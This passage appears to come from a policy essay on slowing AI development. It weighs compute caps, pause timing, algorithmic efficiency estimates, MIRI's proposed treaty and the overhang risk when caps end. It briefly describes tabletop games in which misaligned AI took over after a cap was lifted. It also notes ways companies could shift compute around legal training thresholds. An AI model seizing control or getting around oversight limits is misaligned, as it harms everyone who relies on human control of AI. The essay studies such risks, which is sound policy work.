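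Gan's results also depend on what happens after takeoff. The main scenario assumes the danger ends once AI has overtaken the top experts, on the theory that an AI still under control at that point could help align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late can reduce more of the remaining risk, and rules that slow AI near the end become much more effective. The ceiling then lowers the risk by 52 points instead of 10.5. Anyone who expects the years after takeoff to be dangerous therefore has more reason to save some delay for the end.

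### Whether haste is dangerous in itself

Gan's step hazard is the same whether a company makes an advance in a week or a year. The AI Futures Project seems to disagree, saying that going too quickly is more dangerous late in takeoff. A rushed company might skip tests, or use a new model that nobody understands yet to build the next one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study this question for technology in general. They separate state risk, which depends on the technology people have, from transition risk, which comes from developing more technology. If all the danger is state risk, humanity should hurry through the dangerous stages, because stopping means living with the danger forever. In their example, sending the world back to 1924 might at first make the risk lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

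Transition risk depends on speed in a less obvious way. Suppose the monthly hazard rises with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (the Greek letter zeta). The hazard for each unit of progress then rises with

speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed does not affect the danger of each advance, as Gan assumes for step hazard. Developing a technology is then like a round of Russian roulette, where playing more slowly does not change the risk of each round. If ζ is 2, halving the speed halves the danger of each advance. If ζ is below 1, going slower makes each advance more dangerous.

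This could matter a great deal at the end of takeoff, when AI in Gan's scenario improves 28 times as fast as at the start. If ζ is 2, slowing the last stretch to the starting speed would remove about 96% of its step hazard, even if researchers learned nothing in the extra time, but if ζ is 1, it would remove none.

Slowing down also increases state hazard, because a company spends longer with each model. If it halves its speed and ζ is 2, the step hazard halves but the state hazard doubles. Without new safety knowledge, this slowdown lowers the total hazard only if state hazard was less than a third of it to begin with. Gan divides the hazard equally between the two, in which case the total would rise by a quarter.

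The revised version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But it says that faster growth does increase transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. In that case, the best speed is above zero but may be lower than the present one. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the passage on transition risk but takes the paper's conclusion as an argument against slowing down, on the grounds that people escape risk by outrunning it.

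The paper's argument for speed also concerns technology as a whole. It depends on protective technologies speeding up along with dangerous ones and on people spending more on safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule while the technology becomes more dangerous. Speeding up the technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI could fit this example if capabilities advance quickly while regulators and human researchers work at their usual pace, but it would fit much less well if AI sped up safety research just as much.

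### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguish what people learn about a technology's dangers by scaling it up from what they learn just by letting time pass. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. The economists do not choose a date for slowing down.

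Suppose a new system has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it brings society a benefit of 1 each year. Otherwise it does harm of 3 each year. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.2 a year, or 0.4 over two years. If a year's wait would reveal whether it was good, society would do better to wait and release it only if it was, for an expected value of 0.8 over the same two years. But a company that received the full benefit and bore only a third of the harm would expect 1.2 from releasing it now and 0.8 from waiting, so it would release it now.

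If nobody learned anything by waiting, a year's delay would lose half the benefit. The case for an early slowdown is therefore strongest when people can learn simply by waiting, for example because slow side effects of existing systems are still appearing. It is weaker when researchers need a stronger model before they can learn more.

The paper's solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company may go as slowly as it likes without penalty. This uses the company's private knowledge. Because the company is keener on the technology than society is, it will hold back only when it has seen something worrying, in which case society would want it to hold back too.

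Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it favours risk. They also prove that it is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would always want to keep. This would be an advantage over a promise to pause later, which may look too expensive when the time comes. But they assume that the regulator wants what is best for society, and a real one may also want to please an industry or win an election.

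The result leaves open whether the cap should be tight now or later. An extension in which society uses the time to reduce the harm gives some support to acting early, because it assumes that harm is harder to fix once a technology has grown large. That assumption is close to the opposite of Bostrom's burst of progress. The authors nevertheless think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and a speed limit based on the evidence might well have tightened afterwards.

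### What safety researchers could find out

The most useful thing to know is whether safety methods keep working as models improve. Researchers could develop a method on one model, apply it unchanged to the next few generations, and measure how much of its effect remains. They would have to choose the methods in advance, because people tend to remember the ones that lasted.

If six generations of models separate the start of takeoff from its end, losing just about 11% of early safety knowledge with each generation would leave only half of it by the end. A method that lost half its effect with each generation would have less than 2% left after six. If all safety knowledge faded that quickly, a month's pause at the start of takeoff would be worth about 0.012 under Gan's formula, a tenth of the original figure. Pauses somewhat later would be worth about as little, unless stronger models also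 made research much more productive.

Some benefits of a pause probably last longer than others. A test that detects lying from a model's written reasoning may fail on a model that reasons in some other way. Trained auditors and secure data centres should stay useful for longer. A pause spent mainly on training auditors and securing data centres could come early, while one meant for studying how a particular model behaves would have to wait until that model exists.

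It would also help to measure how much safety research improves as models do, by giving successive models the same safety problems and the same amount of compute. Anthropic's models have done much better than two human researchers on one such project, but that project had a score to improve. If the gains appear only on problems with a score, they give little reason to expect a burst of progress on the harder question of whether an AI can be trusted. The gains would also have to come early enough in takeoff to be useful, and in Gan's scenario even a threefold improvement mostly comes too late.

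Companies could use their own records to compare models they developed quickly with models of similar capability that took longer, and count the serious problems that testers missed in each. If testers missed many more in the rushed models, that would be a good reason to slow the fastest part of takeoff, regardless of how safety knowledge changed.

Some early safety research would not require an early slowdown. In Gan's main scenario, a rule that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, and leaves capability research alone, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 29 percentage points without delaying AI. A government that wanted to save its one year of delay for takeoff could still require this now. The companies would lose some revenue but would not fall behind China, at least until the lost revenue left them less money for chips.

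## Why algorithms keep improving when training compute is capped

Gan's model assumes that a pause stops capability research completely, so a month's pause delays AI by a month. A month under a compute cap delays it by less than a month, because companies can keep finding more efficient methods. These increase effective compute even while the cap holds training compute fixed.

Suppose that training compute for the largest models grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold. Without a cap, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and under a fixed cap it grows 3-fold. Capabilities tend to rise by about the same amount each time effective compute grows tenfold, so the two speeds have to be compared on a log scale:

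log 3 / log 13.5 ≈ 0.42

With the cap in place, AI would advance at about 42% of its former speed, so each year under the cap would delay it by about seven months. To keep capabilities from advancing, a government would have to keep lowering the cap, from 10²⁶ operations to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, one 27th of the original level.

All this assumes that efficiency would grow as fast under a cap as it does now. Researchers disagree about whether it would, and about how fast it grows now.

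### Estimates of the two rates

The growth of compute is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses fivefold for compute, and cites a range of two- to sixfold for efficiency.

Efficiency is much harder to measure. Researchers can choose a test score and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, or they can fit a statistical model to the compute, release dates and scores of many models. Both methods need figures for training compute, which companies often keep secret, and tests that stay useful for years, which are rare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects central estimates of efficiency gains that range from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year. Anson Ho, who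 wrote it, guesses 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Estimates based on prices are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given score with openly available models, removes the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware, and attributes a drop of about threefold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that this roughly agrees with older estimates based on training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, suggests a far higher figure.

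The table shows how much depends on this number, assuming compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and the cap starts at 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Speed of progress under a fixed cap, compared with no cap | Cap that holds capabilities still after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 41% | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 53% | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 59% | 1.0 × 10²³ |
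| 60-fold | 72% | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The 60-fold figure measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Companies can catch up partly through distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. This reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but does not by itself take a model beyond its teacher. If a cap prevented anyone from training a stronger teacher, distillation would soon stop contributing to progress at the frontier. The higher rows are therefore a better guide to how soon a small group could copy today's best models, while the lower rows are a better guide to how fast the best models would improve under a cap.

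A cap may also slow AI less if it comes later, because compute might already be growing more slowly by then. The leading companies have added chips faster than the rest of the world, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that they may take a much larger share of the total within a few years. Their growth would then depend on chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, AI under a fixed cap would advance at about 55% of its uncapped speed.

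### Barnett's 36 innovations

Researchers need computing power to find better methods, so a cap could slow efficiency gains too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much they have used. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

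Many of the innovations took very little compute. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, less than a millionth of a 10²⁶ cap. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a large model over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit.

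Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. Limiting the development of each innovation to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting the hardware to eight H100s. A cap of 10²⁶ operations is far looser than either limit.

The experiments behind algorithmic innovations are getting bigger. The number of operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding cases where it was negligible, and the amount of hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. A strict cap would then slow research more than it would have in the past, but a cap of 10²⁶ operations would still allow 100 times what the median experiment needs.

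These figures leave out failed experiments, which may have used a lot of compute, and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model. They also exclude unpublished work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably waste less of it. The more serious problem is that the count gives a small adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations could account for most of the progress or hardly any of it.

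### Gains that appear only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates improvements that help at any size from those that need a lot of compute. The researchers tested several of these improvements on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows how many times less compute each change needed to match the unmodified model. A figure below 1 means the change needed more compute.

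| Change | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (skips some comparisons between words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

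The group correctly concludes that hardware limits alone could not stop progress, since some changes help even tiny models. But the same table suggests that the benefit may fade as models grow. The combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, although multi-query and sparse attention improved from harmful to nearly neutral. We can't infer from two models this small and this similar what happens in one thousands of times larger.

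In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) guesses that algorithmic improvements that need scale account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. He discusses DeepSeek-V3, which people often cite as proof that a company can get around a shortage of chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on better chips without outperforming it. But DeepSeek's most useful methods work best in large models, and the model still needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have forbidden it, though a cap of 10²⁶ would not.

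*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed the newer improvements from a small model and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They then trained Transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute.

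Extending these trends to 2023 budgets gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a log scale, 88% of that gain came from moving from the LSTM to the Transformer and from better balancing model size with the amount of data. Most of the apparently steady progress may have come from these two discoveries becoming more valuable as companies spent more. If so, limits on compute, including legal ones, could also substantially slow algorithmic progress.

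Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this could mean for a cap, using figures from an earlier version of the study. When compute budgets grew, efficiency doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it doubled every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. To hold capabilities still for three years, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ at the slower rate, compared with 2.8 × 10²⁴ at the faster one. Without a cap, if compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency 3.3-fold, effective compute would grow 16.5-fold. Under a cap, with efficiency growing 1.9-fold, it would grow about 23% as fast (log 1.9 / log 16.5), compared with a little over 42% if efficiency kept growing 3.3-fold. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than people had thought and that there is less need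 to ban research.

There are good reasons not to rely on the 23% figure. Ho notes that the group's experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, so the results for large models are extrapolated from much smaller ones. Almost all of the progress at 10¹⁸ came from the Transformer, and nobody knows when a comparable advance will be found. A cap of 10²⁶ is also high enough for many scale-dependent methods to work well, including undiscovered ones, and excludes only the gains that need larger runs.

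Conversely, Forethought argues that algorithmic progress is harder to restrain when compute keeps growing, because good methods become more obvious as training runs get bigger. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today, so researchers would almost certainly notice its advantage. Plan A would face this problem because it would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress.

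Research on finished models points to a similar difference between the frontier and everyone else. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. Over the same period, the best model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, and compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach one low score fell 50-fold.

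A cap would therefore probably slow the front-runner a lot and its followers much less. But the models in this study mostly predate the reasoning models that now lead the field, which have made compute a worse predictor of ability.

### What a count of training operations misses

A reasoning model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI, in an article written with people from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with extra reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to train the original model. Spending the same amount of compute on additional ordinary training would have changed the scores very little.

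Legal thresholds count all operations in the main stages of training equally. A company close to its cap could shift compute from ordinary training to reasoning. It could also use compute that the rules may not count. President Biden's order left out the compute used to generate artificial training data, though the European Union's AI Act includes it. Neither counts the training of reward models, which grade a model's answers while it learns. When a small model learns from a large one, the rules typically count only the small model's training. In an early example, the small model kept 97% of the large model's ability with 3% of the compute.

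Some gains come after training, when a model is allowed to think for longer, search the web or run code, and a cap on training compute limits none of these. Epoch AI still thinks compute thresholds are useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because regulators can check them and the most capable models will probably still be among the most expensive to train. Using a threshold this way is much less demanding than using it to stop capabilities from improving.

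Companies could also keep improving their data. Ho suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the data and model designs of 2019 with those of 2025. Better data seemed to explain most of the improvement, although they call this a naive reading of their result. Filtering text or writing better exercises for a model takes some compute, but far less than a frontier training run.

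Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The companies kept increasing their spending on chips during this period, so this progress shows what could happen under a limit on each training run, but not under a limit on all their computing.

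### Capping one run or all development

Those two limits are very far apart. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year for research and training. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that speed, half of OpenAI's chips could complete five runs of 10²⁶ operations every week. Even at a fifth of that speed, they could complete one a week.

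Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A cap on the compute used in each training run would therefore hardly restrict the company's experiments. If the cap made the largest run illegal, OpenAI could use those chips for more experiments, and its methods might improve faster than before.

Limiting all of a developer's compute would affect research directly. Barnett describes two ways to do it. A regulator could give each developer a budget of operations, such as 10²¹ a month, and enforce it through cloud providers or counters on the chips. Or it could limit the hardware a developer may own and use. Either fixed limit would restrict research more each year as experiments needed more compute.

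A limit on all compute would be more disruptive than a cap on training compute, because the same chips also serve customers. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum compute shares are one way to protect those customers while limiting research. The limit would also have to reach beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute is outside them, so a rule that covered only those companies would leave most of the world's AI chips available to others. Chips left idle by the limit would also be dangerous if it ended suddenly.

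To offset algorithmic progress, a regulator would do better to measure it and lower the cap accordingly than to follow a schedule fixed in 2026. The table of growth rates shows how badly such a schedule could miss. The regulator could have a laboratory train a model just under the cap each year with the best known methods and test what it can do. The laboratory would need to know the companies' unpublished methods, or its model would be weaker than theirs.

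A falling cap also affects more and more organizations. Only a few rich companies can train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but by mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. The cap would eventually reach start-ups and universities, which have done nothing to cause the problem and would have good reason to oppose it.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI would restrict research on algorithms as well as training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but since some of these already exceed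 the limit, the full version (2025) also forbids training them further with more than 10²³ operations.

Under MIRI's proposal, no one could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running all year, they could carry out about 5 × 10²³ operations, about 190 times fewer than a 10²⁶ training run. If efficiency grew threefold a year, a hidden group with such a cluster could match today's 10²⁶ models in just under five years. It would take a little over two years at tenfold growth, and about eight at Forethought's slower rate. It would probably take longer than these estimates, because the cluster might not have enough memory and a year-long training run is risky. But the estimates show why MIRI does not want to rely on the cap alone.

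The agreement would ban research that makes general AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because better methods can advance AI even without more compute. They say that algorithmic progress could eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They also worry that another discovery like the Transformer, which by one estimate was equal to about two years of normal progress, might come with little warning.

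To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. A technical body would revise the thresholds as AI changed, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

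The research ban might reach as far as an earlier draft, *Article VIII*, under which countries could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Much of what makes a general model more capable is ordinary computer science, such as faster arithmetic and better ways to store data, and a nervous official could object to much of it. Since new methods are hard to track, a ban would stop open publication and large research teams far more reliably than it would stop every discovery. That might be enough to slow progress considerably, because researchers build on one another's work.

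Forethought's argument would make the ban less necessary, but only if most future gains depend on larger runs. Anyone unsure of that could still want limits on the most important research, with a higher compute cap than MIRI's.

### AI researchers under a cap

AI may soon produce most of the algorithmic improvements made under a cap. A limit on the size of training runs would not stop a company from running thousands of copies of its best existing model as researchers. How quickly they made progress would depend on whether more thinking can replace more experiments.

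Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well AI labour can replace compute in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and got opposite answers from two models. In one, AI labour could largely replace compute, so progress could accelerate with the same number of chips. The other accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in it extra labour was almost useless without extra compute. They say that their data are limited, so the difference comes mainly from an assumption about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

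Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would speed up by itself, with human labour and training compute held fixed. Suppose that methods become 1% more efficient. This changes the amount of new improvement in the next period by a%, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. It also makes AI more capable by c%, and each 1% of capability adds b% to the new improvement. Progress accelerates if

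a + b × c > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4 and b × c is 0.3, so the sum is 0.7. Methods keep improving, but the rate of growth falls. If AI becomes a better researcher and b × c rises to 0.7, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up each year, even with the same number of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to pass this threshold. They put the figure at roughly 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and it had been rising. Algorithmic progress would therefore probably have slowed gradually if total compute had been capped in September 2026. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is a reason to expect less of a slowdown now, although Anthropic was also adding compute.

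The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that millions of very capable AI researchers would still have to divide their work and combine the results, which could limit how fast they advanced. They would also need chips to run on. A limit on all computing therefore restricts the number of AI researchers as well as their experiments, while a limit on each training run restricts neither.

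### Early caps and late caps

Capping training compute early does not remove the need for a low cap later. Suppose a government wants no model to exceed what 10²⁷ operations could achieve with the methods of December 2026. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the cap in December 2029 has to be 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, whether the government introduced it in 2026 or 2029. An early start helps if it slows algorithmic research, or if it prevents models that would make later control much harder.

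Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that inspection becomes harder once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it, so inspectors have to watch much smaller clusters and check how people use chips as well as how they train on them. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. Algorithmic progress is also almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a published method.

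Waiting would also give regulators time to learn which abilities are dangerous and how much compute they require, so they could avoid a limit as strict as MIRI's, which would prohibit many harmless models. A fixed cap would also weaken less during a short slowdown. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, their efficiency does not quite double in three months. A fixed cap without a research ban could therefore be enough for a slowdown of a few months when transformative AI is near, as long as AI had not greatly sped up algorithmic research by then.

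That condition may well fail if the slowdown starts at the Automated Coder milestone. If AI tripled the speed of algorithmic progress, a tenfold yearly gain would become a thousandfold one, and three months would bring a gain of more than fivefold. A late cap would then have to cover all development compute from the first day, including the chips that run the AI researchers. Companies would resist that far more than a limit on the size of their next training run.

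Waiting weakens a research ban more than any other measure. MIRI's version depends on human experts being few enough to interview, and interviews are of little use if a company's models make the discoveries. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would require at least some limits on research. He wants governments to begin now by locating AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. These steps wouldn't stop a training run, but officials would learn from them how much longer they could limit research by watching researchers.

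## What happens when a compute cap is lifted

A compute cap may end because a government repeals it, a court strikes it down, or the treaty behind it collapses. If chipmakers have kept making chips in the meantime, companies could then advance much faster than they did before the cap. This is the overhang objection, and it leads some people who fear AI to oppose limits on compute.

If the world's installed computing power doubles every six months, 16 times as much compute will be available when a two-year freeze on larger training runs ends. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip production is growing, the increase will be about sixfold. Better algorithms add to the jump after the cap is lifted only if companies could not use them under the cap, either because the rules forbade them or because they work only in larger models.

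Without the freeze, companies would have had the same chips, but they would have gone through four doublings one at a time, with a chance to test the models in between. After a freeze, they could try to go through all four at once.

The leap would be most worrying if AI were about to take over AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes takeoff about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. At that rate, 16 times as much compute would shorten an 18-month takeoff to about two and a half months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, which would shorten the takeoff to about six and a half months.

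Under Plan A, the stock of compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought calculates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year might last two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the takeoff might last a day or less. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt a takeoff, and each would have reason to fear that another would go first.

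People who think AI is almost certain to kill everyone without a deal would lose little by taking this risk. Someone who puts the danger at 10% because they expect a shortage of chips to prevent a fast takeoff has much more to lose, since the deal would end the shortage.

### When an early cap is costly

The effect of lifting a cap largely depends on whether a company that resumes larger training runs catches up to where it would have been without the cap, or continues at its old rate from where it stopped. If companies continue at the old rate, a two-year freeze delays all later models by two years and there is no jump. If they catch up fully, the delay disappears soon after the freeze ends. In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, expects something in between.

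Companies are unlikely to catch up fully after a cap is lifted because they learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better if the company had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with later research, and a cap reduces these benefits. AI Impacts doubts that history offers a good comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost progress a company would recover.

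Even a full catch-up is not always dangerous. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 2032 without a freeze, and a freeze lasts from 2027 to 2029. If companies catch up by 2030, they rush through models that are still fairly safe, and dangerous AI still arrives in 2032. The freeze achieves little beyond what safety researchers learn from it, but it does not speed up the last stage of progress before dangerous AI. If dangerous AI would have arrived in 2028, the same freeze delays it until 2029, but companies may then develop it in a rush.

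An early cap is therefore most likely to backfire if it lasts until dangerous AI is within reach and then ends suddenly. A three-month pause near the end would leave only 1.4 times as much compute available when it lifted, which supports the case for a short, late pause. But if a long cap holds and nobody can evade it, the accumulated chips do no harm.

A cap can end suddenly for many reasons, such as an expiry date or a government's panic about a foreign rival's progress. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

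The AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises that began with the United States and China wanting a deal like Plan A. In one, the players limited how much compute companies could use for AI development but did not check how the companies used it. The limit was so tight that safety research made little progress. A few years later in the game, a new administration removed the limit, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalled in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that something like this happened about twice. We cannot estimate how likely this outcome is from a few games, but they suggest that a cap should leave enough compute for safety research.

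A cap might also shrink the overhang by discouraging investment. If investors no longer expected larger models, they would pay for fewer data centres. If this slowed the doubling of compute to once a year, a two-year freeze would end with four times as much compute available as when it began, instead of 16 times. But revenue from existing models could still pay for many new chips. A cap with a fixed expiry date could leave a particularly large overhang, because companies would have good reason to stockpile chips before it ended.

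### When catching up lowers the risk

In Gan's model of the takeoff period, rushing through the dangerous stages of AI development can be safer than taking them slowly, contrary to what the overhang objection assumes. Some of the risk grows with each month a company has a dangerous AI system, and a company that resumes development with more chips spends fewer months with each one.

Gan considers the extreme case in which nobody learns anything from safety research. A company stops all capability research for 12 months while its compute keeps doubling every six months, then goes back to spending half its compute on capability research. If the pause comes at the start of takeoff, the company then moves twice as fast through the first stages and about 35% faster through the last, so takeoff ends only 5.2 months late.

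The pause changes the cumulative hazard by

hazard while waiting − hazard avoided by moving faster afterwards

A pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during the wait and avoids 0.201, a net change of −0.173, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. Later pauses avoid nearly the same hazard, but waiting becomes more dangerous as the company's model becomes more capable. The added and avoided hazards are equal if the pause starts in month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk. If takeoff would have lasted 36 months without a pause, pausing at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 percentage points, but a pause still lowers the risk if it starts before month 30.

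The result holds only if the danger of having a model rises steeply with its capability. If every model were equally dangerous to have, the pause would raise the risk, because takeoff would still take longer overall. The result also applies only to a complete stop to capability research after the Automated Coder milestone. If only training compute were capped, the company would keep improving its algorithms, and its models would grow more dangerous while the cap lasted.

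The most doubtful assumption is that the monthly danger of developing stronger models rises only in proportion to the speed of development. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ζ = 1 case, in which moving faster doesn't make any single advance more dangerous.

Gan warns that catching up could add risk if ζ is above 1. If ζ is 2, so that doubling the speed doubles the danger of each advance, the same pause at the start of takeoff adds about 0.29 to the hazard from advances. This outweighs the benefit and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. The pause stops helping once ζ is above about 1.6. Because nobody has measured ζ for AI, the result is useful against claims that an overhang would certainly make a pause harmful, but it gives little support for pausing.

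A company can choose not to catch up after a pause. After a one-year pause, it has four times as much compute, so it could return to its original pace by spending an eighth of its compute on capability research instead of half. The table shows the chance of catastrophe after a one-year pause early in takeoff, with ζ equal to 1.

| After the pause | Safety research teaches nothing | Safety research works as well as Gan assumes |
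|---|---|---|
| The company catches up as fast as it can | 70% | 20% |
| The company keeps to its original pace | 76% | 15% |

Catching up lowers the risk by about five percentage points if safety research is useless, and raises it by about five, from 15% to 20%, if the research works. Part of that increase comes from timing, because the pause starts six weeks later in the 20% case than in the 15% case.

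### Ending a cap without a jump

A government that wants to avoid a jump can raise the limit in steps. Suppose a two-year freeze has left 16 times as much compute available as the limit allows, and installed compute is still doubling every six months. If the limit doubles every two months, it catches up with the available compute in a year, and if it doubles every three months, it takes two years. If it doubles only every six months, it never catches up. Officials could test the newest models before each increase and hold the limit if the results were bad.

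AI Impacts recommends deciding what will follow a compute cap before adopting one, and suggests either a limit that rises gradually or safety tests for large training runs. Both would prolong the slowdown and require continued government support. Neither would help much if a new president or a court abolished all the rules at once.

Shifting chips from research to serving customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would keep the chips in use. But companies could spend the revenue on more chips and move the shifted chips back to research once the rule ended.

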